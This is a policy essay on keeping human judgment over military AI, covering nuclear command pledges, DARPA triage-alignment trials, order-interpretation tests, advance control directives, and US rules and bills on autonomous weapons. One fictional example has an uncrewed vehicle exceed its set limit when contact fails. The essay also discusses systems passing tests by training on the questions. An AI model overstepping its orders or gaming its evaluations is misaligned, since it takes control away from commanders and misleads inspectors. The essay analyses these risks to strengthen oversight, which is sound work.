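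The same reasons make the pledge less of an achievement, because it is easy to promise not to do something that neither side wants to do. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said after the 2024 meeting that the pledge did not arise from a fear that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The pledge can still be useful as a start. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) describes the emphasis on human control as a modest entry point for wider arms control talks with China.

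The incentives are different for a weak state that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a surprise attack. Such a state has a reason to consider letting a machine decide whether to launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to states that are growing weaker relative to their rivals. A 2022 law requires North Korean forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. "Automatically" may mean that officers have standing orders, and there is no public evidence that a machine would decide.

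Self-interest also gives states much less reason to keep AI out of warning and advice. Software that spots a launch sooner or sorts more satellite images offers a real advantage, and a state may fear falling behind without it. States could still limit themselves without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends considering this approach because international limits are so hard to verify. For example, a government could analyze its satellite and radar data with separate software written by different teams. This would make its own false alarms easier to catch, even if its rival did nothing similar.

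### One elected person

In practically every nuclear-armed state, a single head of state appears to hold the authority to order a nuclear attack, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. A pledge of human control keeps machines from taking over that authority, but it gives voters and legislators no say in how it is used. An American president can order the first use of nuclear weapons without asking Congress, even though Congress has the power to declare war. Voters could do little about a bad decision afterward, because a nuclear war might prevent the next election.

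Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, argued for major changes to the American procedure, both to constrain a president who tried to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause and to prevent a president from being pushed into hasty retaliation. The first problem is easier to solve, because a country that is not under attack has time to consult. Members of Congress have proposed a law that would forbid first use without a declaration of war. But no legislature could meet in the ten minutes after a warning, so it can influence the decision whether to retaliate only in advance, by asking who tests the warning software and whether the president would see any evidence from other sources.

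Officers as well as the president can stop a mistaken launch. They assess the warning, pass on the order and turn the keys, and American officers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. Software that carried the president's order straight to the missiles would be consistent with the Biden-Xi statement, because a human would still have made the decision, but it would remove everyone who could refuse to carry it out. Congress could object to such a system on the basis of the phrase "positive human actions" in the US statute, but only if it knew that someone was building one.

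## Tests of whether a machine decides as its commander would

Governments have promised to keep the nuclear launch decision for people, but their armed forces want machines to make many smaller decisions. Before delegating a decision, an army could give a machine and a trusted officer the same problems and check whether they make similar choices. The most developed attempt at this comes from battlefield medicine.

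### How a machine copies a medic

In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, announced a programme called In the Moment. It began with triage, in which a medic with too little time and equipment chooses whom to treat first. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's definition of a difficult domain as one where "trusted decision-makers disagree" and "no right answer exists". Because researchers cannot mark an algorithm's choices in such a domain as correct or incorrect, they measure how closely those choices match a particular person's.

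*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team recorded people's choices. Participants worked through triage scenarios, choosing between several courses of action in each. The scenarios tested particular attributes, meaning stable tendencies in how a person decides. One attribute was the weight a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible. Medics who score high on it treat the patients most likely to survive, while those who score low treat the most badly injured. Another was the weight given to survivors' quality of life. DARPA (2023) suggested that attributes might also include how a decision-maker responds to time pressure.

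Because nobody is perfectly consistent, the team recorded each attribute as a probability distribution, which shows how often a person leans each way. It then compared this with the algorithm's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. In its usual form, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For example, if a medic chooses the likelier survivor 80% of the time and an algorithm does so 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.03. If the algorithm does so 20% of the time, which is the opposite preference, the divergence is still only 0.28.

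The algorithm also needs a way to imitate the profile. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the DARPA contractor Kitware, describes a method in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option rated closest to the target. If the medic's target is 0.7 and the model rates three options at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the program picks the second.

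### What the trials found

Turek (2024), who managed the programme, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. The trials therefore test whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that decides as they do.

In the first proper trial, Cohn's team tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors and nurses, and found that closeness did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The team blamed the small number of scenarios. It had used about 12 per attribute, but estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50. The next study used only six, but made the trade-offs clearer by showing how severe each injury was. This time closeness predicted trust for the attribute about saving lives, but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the team re-scored the answers against those of a larger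 reference group. Re-scoring old data is a reasonable way to develop a measure, but the measure then needs testing on new people.

Later results from the programme's evaluation team are more encouraging. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report a trial with 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The correlation between closeness of match and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together, so closeness accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between a matched and an unmatched algorithm, they chose the matched one 85% of the time. These findings are compatible because even a slight preference can settle a forced choice. The 85% also equals the programme's second-phase target, which Kitware says was an increase from 60%.

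Untrained people show a similar tendency. Smith and colleagues gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians and found that the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Whether the AI explained its choice had no statistically clear effect on trust ratings.

The 85% figure comes from choices between two algorithms, so it does not show how many medics would have preferred to keep the decision or give it to a colleague. DARPA (2022) originally planned to include a human professional in the comparison, without telling the judges which decisions came from a person. Participants in British trials also learned of the AI only after the exercise, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*. Hiding the AI keeps prejudice against machines out of the results, but medics in a war would presumably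 know they were delegating to a machine and might be less willing to do so.

These figures measure whether medics would hand over the decision, not whether more casualties would survive. That willingness matters because Kitware describes the second phase as aiming for "human-off-the-loop delegation", in which nobody supervises individual choices.

### Whether a system understands its orders

A medic's profile describes general preferences, but a commander also needs a machine to understand a particular order. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test of this for AI agents that take instructions in ordinary language. Before the army deploys the system, operators write typical instructions and record what they mean by each one. A separate team then tries to mislead the system by changing the context, as an enemy could with false intelligence or faked sensor readings. The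 testers compare the system's interpretations with the recorded meanings and calculate an Interpretive Alignment Score (IAS):

IAS = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Here n is the number of instructions. Each d is the distance between what the operator meant and how the system interpreted it, from 0 (the same meaning) to 1 (a completely different meaning). The agency buying the system sets the minimum score for deployment. Sahoo also suggests an alert if the score falls below 0.7 during use.

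Suppose the test has 20 instructions. The system interprets 18 of them perfectly, including orders to patrol, report, follow a vehicle and return to base. The other two are orders to abort an attack, and the system takes both to mean that it should finish the attack first. Each of these errors has a distance of 1, so the score is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. That is well above the alert level, although the system failed both orders to abort and would have scored zero if they had been scored separately.

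The choice of distance measure can make the problem even harder to see. Software that compares sentences often rates a statement and its negation as similar because they share most of their words. If it put "abort the attack" and "do not abort the attack" only 0.2 apart, the same two failures would give a score of 0.98. Testers should therefore measure distance by what the system would do next, at least for orders to fire or stop firing.

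Two orders to abort are also too few to show how reliably a system obeys them. Even if a system obeyed 20 out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. As with the wargames, showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure. That is feasible in simulation, where one order can be tried in many settings.

The test is useful whatever the score, because operators have to write down what they mean, and two of them may find that they mean different things by "secure the crossing". If so, the army should agree on a meaning before it attributes the error to the machine.

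### Deciding in advance

Some machines, such as those that defend computer networks, act too fast for a commander to supervise. Others patrol the ocean so slowly that a supervisor's attention wanders, or travel out of radio contact. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders make the decisions for such systems beforehand, in a document called an advance control directive. Devitt bases this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

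Before signing, the commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. The directive would then list:

- the system's abilities and weaknesses, and the terrain and weather it can handle
- the missions it may carry out, and the legal rules that apply
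- the commander's goals and tolerance for risk
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander answers for
- safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged machine
- the records the system must keep.

A test would also have to cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel that comes across a stranded ship should help the people aboard, even if helping reveals the vessel's position.

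Devitt acknowledges a serious problem with the medical model. A good deal of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot discuss every possibility in enough depth. Devitt replies that an army can limit a machine to a small set of functions, and that the machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The first point is stronger. Directives fail when a situation arises that nobody described, and a machine that sticks to its instructions may handle that worse than a doctor who knows the patient. Directives are therefore more promising for two of Devitt's simpler examples, a robot that looks for trapped miners and a torpedo sent to disable a ship, than for a weapon that searches a town.

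A directive also depends on what the commander knew when signing it. Devitt argues that commanders cannot be morally responsible for a decision if others gave them only part of the relevant information. The Patriot crews' training in 2003 left out earlier test findings about misclassified targets. If their commander had signed a directive, investigators could have checked whether it mentioned those findings and, if not, asked who had left them out.

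### The machine as a subordinate

Devitt calls this approach "meaningful human command". The name is a response to "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that people must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, borrow the term but base it on mission command, in which subordinates choose how to carry out their orders. They argue that constant supervision wastes a machine's speed and fails when an enemy jams the communications link. They want the machine to act instead like a subordinate who may use initiative within limits.

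In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle must carry an unconscious soldier to hospital during a battle. It offers the commander three routes, from a fast one across open ground to a slow, well-hidden one. The commander picks the middle option and orders the vehicle to make contact with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

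The vehicle exceeded a limit but served the commander's intent, which was to save the soldier without exposing the unit. That seems right for an ambulance, since waiting by the tree could have killed the patient, but letting a weapon exceed its limits in the same way would be dangerous. If a machine gets more freedom when it loses contact, an enemy can loosen its limits by jamming it, and so can the army's own jammers. A directive should therefore specify what the machine must do about each limit when nobody answers. An ambulance might keep going, while a weapon about to attack something outside its orders should hold fire.

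Approval after the fact is also weak evidence that the machine did what its commander would have decided. In the story, the commander approved a detour that was going well. If the soldier had died on the way, the commander could have pointed to the 5% limit and blamed the vehicle. In a fairer test, researchers would describe the fallen tree to several officers, without telling them how the journey ended, and ask what they would have wanted.

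In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker gave a mixed answer on whether machines could follow a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues change that answer to yes, citing their story and recent advances in AI. The story shows what they hope for, but only tests like Sahoo's could show whether a real vehicle would follow a commander's intent.

The two versions of meaningful human command also differ on accountability. Hepworth and colleagues leave ultimate authority with the commander but place accountability with the whole unit. Devitt wants to tie each action to specific people, which suits democratic accountability better. A parliamentary committee can question an officer about a directive he or she signed, but when a whole unit is accountable, each member can blame the others.

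### Where agreement is not enough

A machine can match a person's overall distribution of choices and still disagree with that person in every case. Suppose a medic and an algorithm each choose the likelier survivor in five of ten cases, but the algorithm does so in the five cases where the medic does not. The divergence between their distributions is zero, yet they never choose the same patient. A test should therefore also count how often their choices agree.

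An algorithm that matches a medic's decisions in rehearsal may also fail to match them in a new situation. McVay and colleagues report that medics' attribute scores predicted some of what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients. People's tendencies therefore seem to carry over, at least from one kind of triage to another, but the algorithm's imitation of them may not. After a chemical attack, for example, a medic might leave the sickest patient until last because touching that patient would contaminate everyone else. A program that has learned only from gunshot wounds could miss this. Kitware's formula, used by itself, would still pick the closest option even if every option was far from what the medic wanted. It would be safer to set a maximum distance beyond which the program has to ask a person.

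Because trusted people disagree, somebody also has to choose whom to copy. Suppose the day-shift medic tries to save the most lives, while the night-shift medic treats the worst injuries first. Algorithms matched to each of them could both score perfectly and still treat the same casualty differently. As with the drone swarm, the test result depends on whose decision is the standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) notes that anyone who steers a model towards particular attributes must first decide which attributes are acceptable.

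In DARPA's programme, McVay's team measured how far medics favour patients from their own unit, and how far they consider whether patients are to blame for what happened. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded receive treatment. An algorithm matched to a medic who treats comrades before worse-injured enemies could get an excellent score by breaking that rule.

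Software can already imitate such preferences. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of triage questions for steering models towards high or low levels of attributes such as fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", the idea that some patients deserve care more than others. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), an unsteered model treats an injured thief first because the thief's wounds are worse. The version set to high moral desert instead chooses the person who tried to stop the thief. Researchers measure these tendencies because people have them, not to recommend them, but software that faithfully copied an army's medics would reproduce them too.

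One remedy is to remove unlawful options before the program looks for the closest match. This would work fairly well for triage, where the rule is short, but it is harder for an attack, whose legality can depend on weighing civilian harm against military gain. Testers should therefore compare a targeting system with both the commander who will use it and a panel of legally trained officers, who can represent the law's "reasonable commander".

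A machine that matches its commander's decisions can be unhelpful even when those decisions are lawful. When Ray Ramos ordered the shots that wounded two Rangers, he relied on reports that seemed to agree. A machine that copied his judgment and received the same reports would have fired too. Close imitation may suit a machine that stands in for an absent commander, but one meant to catch a commander's mistakes has to be able to reach a different decision.

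### What an inspector could ask for

Legislators could ask for test reports that give more than a total score, with separate results on orders to abort, protected sites and situations that the developers had not seen. They could also ask whose choices the machine copies and who selected that person. In Sahoo's scheme the buying agency sets the minimum score, although it may be under pressure to get the system into service. A legislature could set part of the standard itself, for example by refusing to fund any weapon that fails even one of 300 orders to abort.

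Developers may train a system on the test questions, so an inspector with security clearance should keep some of them secret and repeat the test after each software update. Pentagon policy already requires the department to test autonomous weapons, so its inspectors could probably add these checks without a new law. They could publish the failure rates without revealing the questions.

After an accident, the inspector could compare the machine's log with the commander's directive. If the machine broke the directive, the people who built and tested it would have to explain why. If it followed the directive and still killed civilians, the commander who signed the directive, or whoever had kept a known weakness from that commander, would face questions. This would not work for a weapon like the Molniya, which leaves its own side no log to check.

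## United States rules on autonomous weapons

Testing weapons restrains a military only if rules determine what happens to those that fail. Most such rules for autonomous weapons in the United States are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote for itself in 2012 and revised in 2023. Congress has demanded reports on how the Pentagon uses the directive but has not set its own standard. It tried to in 2026, while President Trump was ordering the Pentagon to update the directive and adopt AI faster.

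### What the directive requires

A Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that this standard concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require manual control or human approval of every attack. For example, an officer who studies a valley, concludes that only enemy tanks are there and launches an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then chooses its own targets. The directive does not ban any type of weapon.

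The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else to stop or get further instructions. It gives no figures, so this rule allows a commander to have a weapon search 500 square kilometres for a day. The rule is still among the directive's more useful ones, because a weapon with faulty target recognition does less harm if it has to stop after 20 minutes. Developers must also test each weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who interferes with it, and the standard rises with the damage an unintended engagement could do.

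Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. Before troops use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. This gives Congress a short list of people to question if the weapon goes wrong.

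The directive exempts some weapons from this review. They include defences such as Patriot and Aegis, which fire on incoming objects under an operator's supervision when an attack is too sudden or too large for people to handle. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way. All exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

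### The dispute with Anthropic

The directive featured prominently in a public dispute in February 2026. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude for the Pentagon's classified networks on terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had instructed officials to write contracts that permit any lawful use of AI. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording. If the company refused, the Pentagon might declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel firms to meet defence needs. According to the Associated Press explainer *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Amodei had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked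 government use of AI.

In his reply of 26 February, Amodei's main concern about autonomous weapons was reliability. He argued that current models were not dependable enough to run weapons with no human involved, but that the country might need such weapons one day and Anthropic would help make them more reliable. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which was already illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

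On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to replace them, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March while the case continued, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington, considering a separate legal basis for the label, declined to suspend it. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned whether the government may punish a supplier over its terms. Neither dealt with how much human control a weapon needs.

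Anthropic and the Pentagon both said they did not want weapons that operated without people, so they were closer than the threats suggest. They disagreed about who would decide if the Pentagon changed its mind. The directive allows a weapon to choose its own targets once an officer has launched it, so "any lawful use" includes weapons that Anthropic's terms would have forbidden. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that week, published a clause barring its models from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the directive requires human judgment rather than human control, that clause by itself rules out much less than Anthropic's terms did.

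### The June order

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced a Biden-era order on AI in defence and intelligence. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The memorandum also settled, at least for the executive branch, whether AI companies can limit how the government uses their products. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with companies that wish to do so, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

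Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The new version must take account of AI's growing abilities and ensure that the systems the Pentagon adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could support stricter rules, since a drone that exceeds its orders does not respect the chain of command, but it could equally be aimed at a commercial model that refuses an instruction.

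The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), objected that the memorandum paid only "lip service" to civil liberties. In July, Tan argued for a modest revision of the definitions. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as far as is publicly known, the 2023 version is still in force. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may learn of a new version before the public does.

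### What Congress already requires

After requiring that briefing, Congress added two more reporting duties. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

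These laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done, but they do not limit what it may do. In a campaign as intense as the one against Iran, a weapon could take part in thousands of strikes under a waiver before the committees heard of it. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Pentagon also need not send a new notice if it extends a waiver beyond the period it first gave.

The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. A targeting model used by a small planning staff could fall below that number and still affect thousands of strikes.

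### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June, when it approved its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 by 18 votes to 9. Its Republican majority accepted provisions on autonomous weapons that, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The provisions also include substantial parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly sponsored with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

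Section 1647 of the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and appears to define it. The definition sets two levels of risk for weapons. Level 1 covers a weapon that poses little or no risk to life "should the system fail to act as designed", and Level 2 covers one that poses a moderate or high risk. The definition does not say what a person must do at either level. It also considers only failures, so it leaves out a munition that acts as designed but kills people because it follows an instruction too literally.

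The section is more specific about equipment. Operators should be able to supervise the weapon, stop it at any stage and take manual control if an enemy jams it. The weapon should also record how it selected targets, so that investigators can review an attack. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and those on supervision, stopping and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". An engineer could therefore design a weapon without a radio and argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design.

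The Arms Control Association says the committee's text would codify the existing review, but the details differ. The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Under the committee's text, one official, either the under secretary for research or anyone else the defence secretary designates, would verify it after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The under secretary for policy, whose job includes considering how a weapon might affect relations with other states, would no longer be guaranteed a part in the decision.

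The Senate bill's exemptions are also broader than the directive's. The directive exempts supervised defences like Patriot from the senior review but not from its other requirements. The bill would exempt them from the whole policy, including its rules on testing, records and training. That would be odd, because one of the training rules would suit Patriot crews well. It calls for regular checks that operators can identify targets and assess threats by themselves, skills that had weakened among the Patriot officers of 2003.

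Two other provisions would do more to reveal deviations. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would have to ensure that each covered system works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. The committee also proposed a repository for records of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. With such a repository, the Patriot units in Kuwait could have learned about the false tracks that a battery in Jordan had already seen. The testing office may struggle with the extra work, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

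The bill would ban some uses outright, including any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes these limits as partly a response to the Anthropic dispute. The ban on lethal force is weaker than the headline suggests, because it depends on the same undefined phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The section also declares a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight.

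### The other bills

The House committee's lighter version would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy. The update would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. A separate House proposal, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would apply a similar standard directly, with some exceptions.

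This wording is about blame, while the Senate's is more about control. A good law would require both a named commander and a stop button. Naming a commander does little to prevent a bad attack, but it helps a legislature find out who was responsible. A stop button prevents more harm, but it does not show who should have pressed it if nobody did.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) has the broadest definition of an autonomous weapon. It covers a weapon system that can "identify, select, or engage" targets, so any one of these would be enough, whereas the Pentagon's definition requires both selecting and attacking. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* stays close to the Pentagon's wording.

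| Measure | What it requires of people | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | In force, as far as is publicly known |
| Senate committee's defence bill | The same phrase, plus "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Left committee in June; went into negotiations with the House |
| House committee's defence bill | A Pentagon policy that preserves "existing human command responsibility" | The House passed its defence bill on 22 July |
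| Kelly's bill | "ultimate human responsibility" | The Senate committee took over large parts of it |
| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Force "subject to human command responsibility" | A House proposal |
| HALO Act | Design and safety requirements for weapons | With the Senate committee since 8 June |

None of these bills is law. Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI note that the Senate committee's text does not directly address the directive's waiver procedure, so it is unclear whether the procedure would survive. The deputy secretary might lose the power to waive the review, because a statute outranks a directive, or the Pentagon might claim that Congress had left that power in place.

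Negotiators from the two chambers reached a compromise, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. The House version of that text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes sections on how much autonomy uncrewed ships must have and on the leadership and annual reports of the testing office. The negotiators could keep, weaken or drop what the Senate committee had proposed, so the committee's June wording may differ from the final terms. Both chambers still have to pass the compromise, and the president has to sign it.

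### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's 12th combatant command. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat French armour.

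The memo, dated 30 November, sets a deadline of 7 January for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command, which should begin work by 1 October 2027. Creating a combatant command requires a law, and the project's leaders were to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the memo says that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the Senate committee had already proposed to permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, so the two branches may disagree more about who gives the command its powers than about whether to create it.

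The command could improve accountability by giving Congress one four-star commander to question. At present, a senator who wants to know why several services' drones share a fault may have to question each service. But the approved mission statement that Vincent quotes is about building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and winning "the cost exchange", and it doesn't mention human judgment. If a commander's superiors measure success by the number of drones in service, the commander has a reason to treat a failed test as a delay, so the testing office needs to be independent and properly funded.

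### A supplier, the executive or the legislature

Amodei's argument about reliability deserved consideration, whatever one thinks of his company's terms. The firm that trained a model has evidence about its weaknesses that nobody else has, and it can warn about them without usurping anyone's authority, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it warns against flying too fast. Parnell's objection is much stronger on whether the United States should have fully autonomous weapons at all, because that is a political decision and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. A supplier's limits also stop applying once the government finds another supplier.

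The executive has more expertise than Congress, can correct a bad rule quickly, and is led by a president whom voters choose. But officials who write a directive can rewrite or waive it, and may do so when the limits matter most. The June memorandum makes this problem worse by removing suppliers who ask for limits, because a company that fears losing its contracts may hesitate to say that its model is unreliable.

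Legislation takes longer to pass, and the defence bill is poorly suited to careful debate because members must accept or reject any weapons policy in it together with $1.14 trillion of spending. But of the three methods, only legislation binds the next president as well as this one, and it requires a public vote. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* favours using the defence bill for this. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find important gaps in their protection of civilians.

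Congress should therefore set minimum requirements for what operators must be able to do, which records a weapon must keep and what its committees must be told. The Pentagon can then decide how each weapon meets them. Suppliers should be required to disclose known weaknesses and be protected from losing business for doing so. A bipartisan Senate bill from October might be a place to start. It would create reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

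### Whether rules would slow American forces

The main objection to these rules appears in Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If China or Russia fields autonomous weapons without such reviews, American soldiers could face weapons faster than their own.

Most of the proposed rules would not slow a weapon in battle, because they apply earlier, to design, testing and approval. They do delay the buying of weapons, so the objection to them is partly valid. In Ukraine, drone makers have to respond quickly to new kinds of jamming. If engineers update a drone's software every six weeks but a senior review takes three months, they will have finished two newer versions by the time reviewers approve the first.

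The Senate committee's text avoids this problem but creates another. Each approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. At one update every six weeks, engineers could change the software 26 times without a new senior review, as long as the Pentagon considered each version similar enough. Yet a small change to the target-recognition program could introduce a flaw into every copy. A better rule would require a fixed set of automatic tests on every update, including several hundred orders to abort, and reserve senior review for changes in what the drone may attack or where. The tests could run overnight in simulation.

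The objection also depends on untested weapons staying in use. After the second Patriot shootdown, an Air Force order effectively took the batteries out of the war. An army that has to ground a fleet of drones during a battle may lose more time than a review would have taken.

Laws also become outdated quickly when the technology changes this fast. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the rules could expire after a year or two unless Congress renews them. This would force members to look at the results, but a president who disliked the rules could wait for them to lapse.

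### A drone cut off from its operator

The Molniya drone that hit a building in Zaporizhzhia had no radio, and its operators had reportedly chosen only a petrol station. Suppose the US Army built a similar drone, and an officer sent it to a fuel depot and left the software to choose which fuel tank to hit.

Directive 3000.09 would not forbid this. The officer would exercise judgment by choosing the depot, and the drone's short flight would limit how long and where it could operate. If it could not finish within those limits, it would have to abort, since it could not request instructions. The army might avoid the senior review by arguing that the tanks at one depot are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

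That argument would fail under the Senate bill, which exempts homing weapons only if an operator has "individually designated" the target by the time of launch and the weapon does not choose among several. As written, the exemption would not cover even the simpler drones that both armies in Ukraine used first, because their pilots pick a vehicle during the flight. Other parts of the bill would seem to prohibit the American Molniya, because personnel must "consistently monitor" such weapons and be able to deactivate one that does not work as intended, and both tasks require a communications link. However, the qualification about system design supports allowing it, so lawyers could argue about which clause prevails. The requirement for manual control under jamming is also hard to meet, since a jammer cuts the link that manual control would need. A fibre-optic cable would solve that problem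 but reduce the weapon's range.

Schiff's HALO Act defines an autonomous weapon as one that acts "without further intervention by or communication with a human operator".

The rules would catch some of this drone's deviations before it was used. Realistic tests should reveal whether it flies into buildings or mistakes water tanks for fuel tanks, provided the test sites resemble the places where it will fight. Legal reviewers should ask what the drone does when a soldier surrenders next to a tank. The rules would do far less about events after launch, such as a bus pulling in beside the tank. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes into a flight that can last twenty, the time limit would still keep any violation to ten minutes at most.

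Like the directive, the Senate committee's text refers to the intentions of the commander and operator but not those of the government. If the president had decided to spare the depot but the launch crew never learned of the decision, the Pentagon would not have to report the strike as an unintended engagement.

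## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Congress can set rules only for American weapons. Governments have mainly sought common rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. In November 2026 its 128 parties could have begun negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but they agreed to keep drafting until 2028 and to decide later whether the result will be legally binding.

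### How one state can stop the talks

The convention's rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which cover landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A state that joins the convention chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. The parties need consensus to adopt a new protocol or to give negotiators a mandate, so in practice either proposal fails if a single party formally objects.

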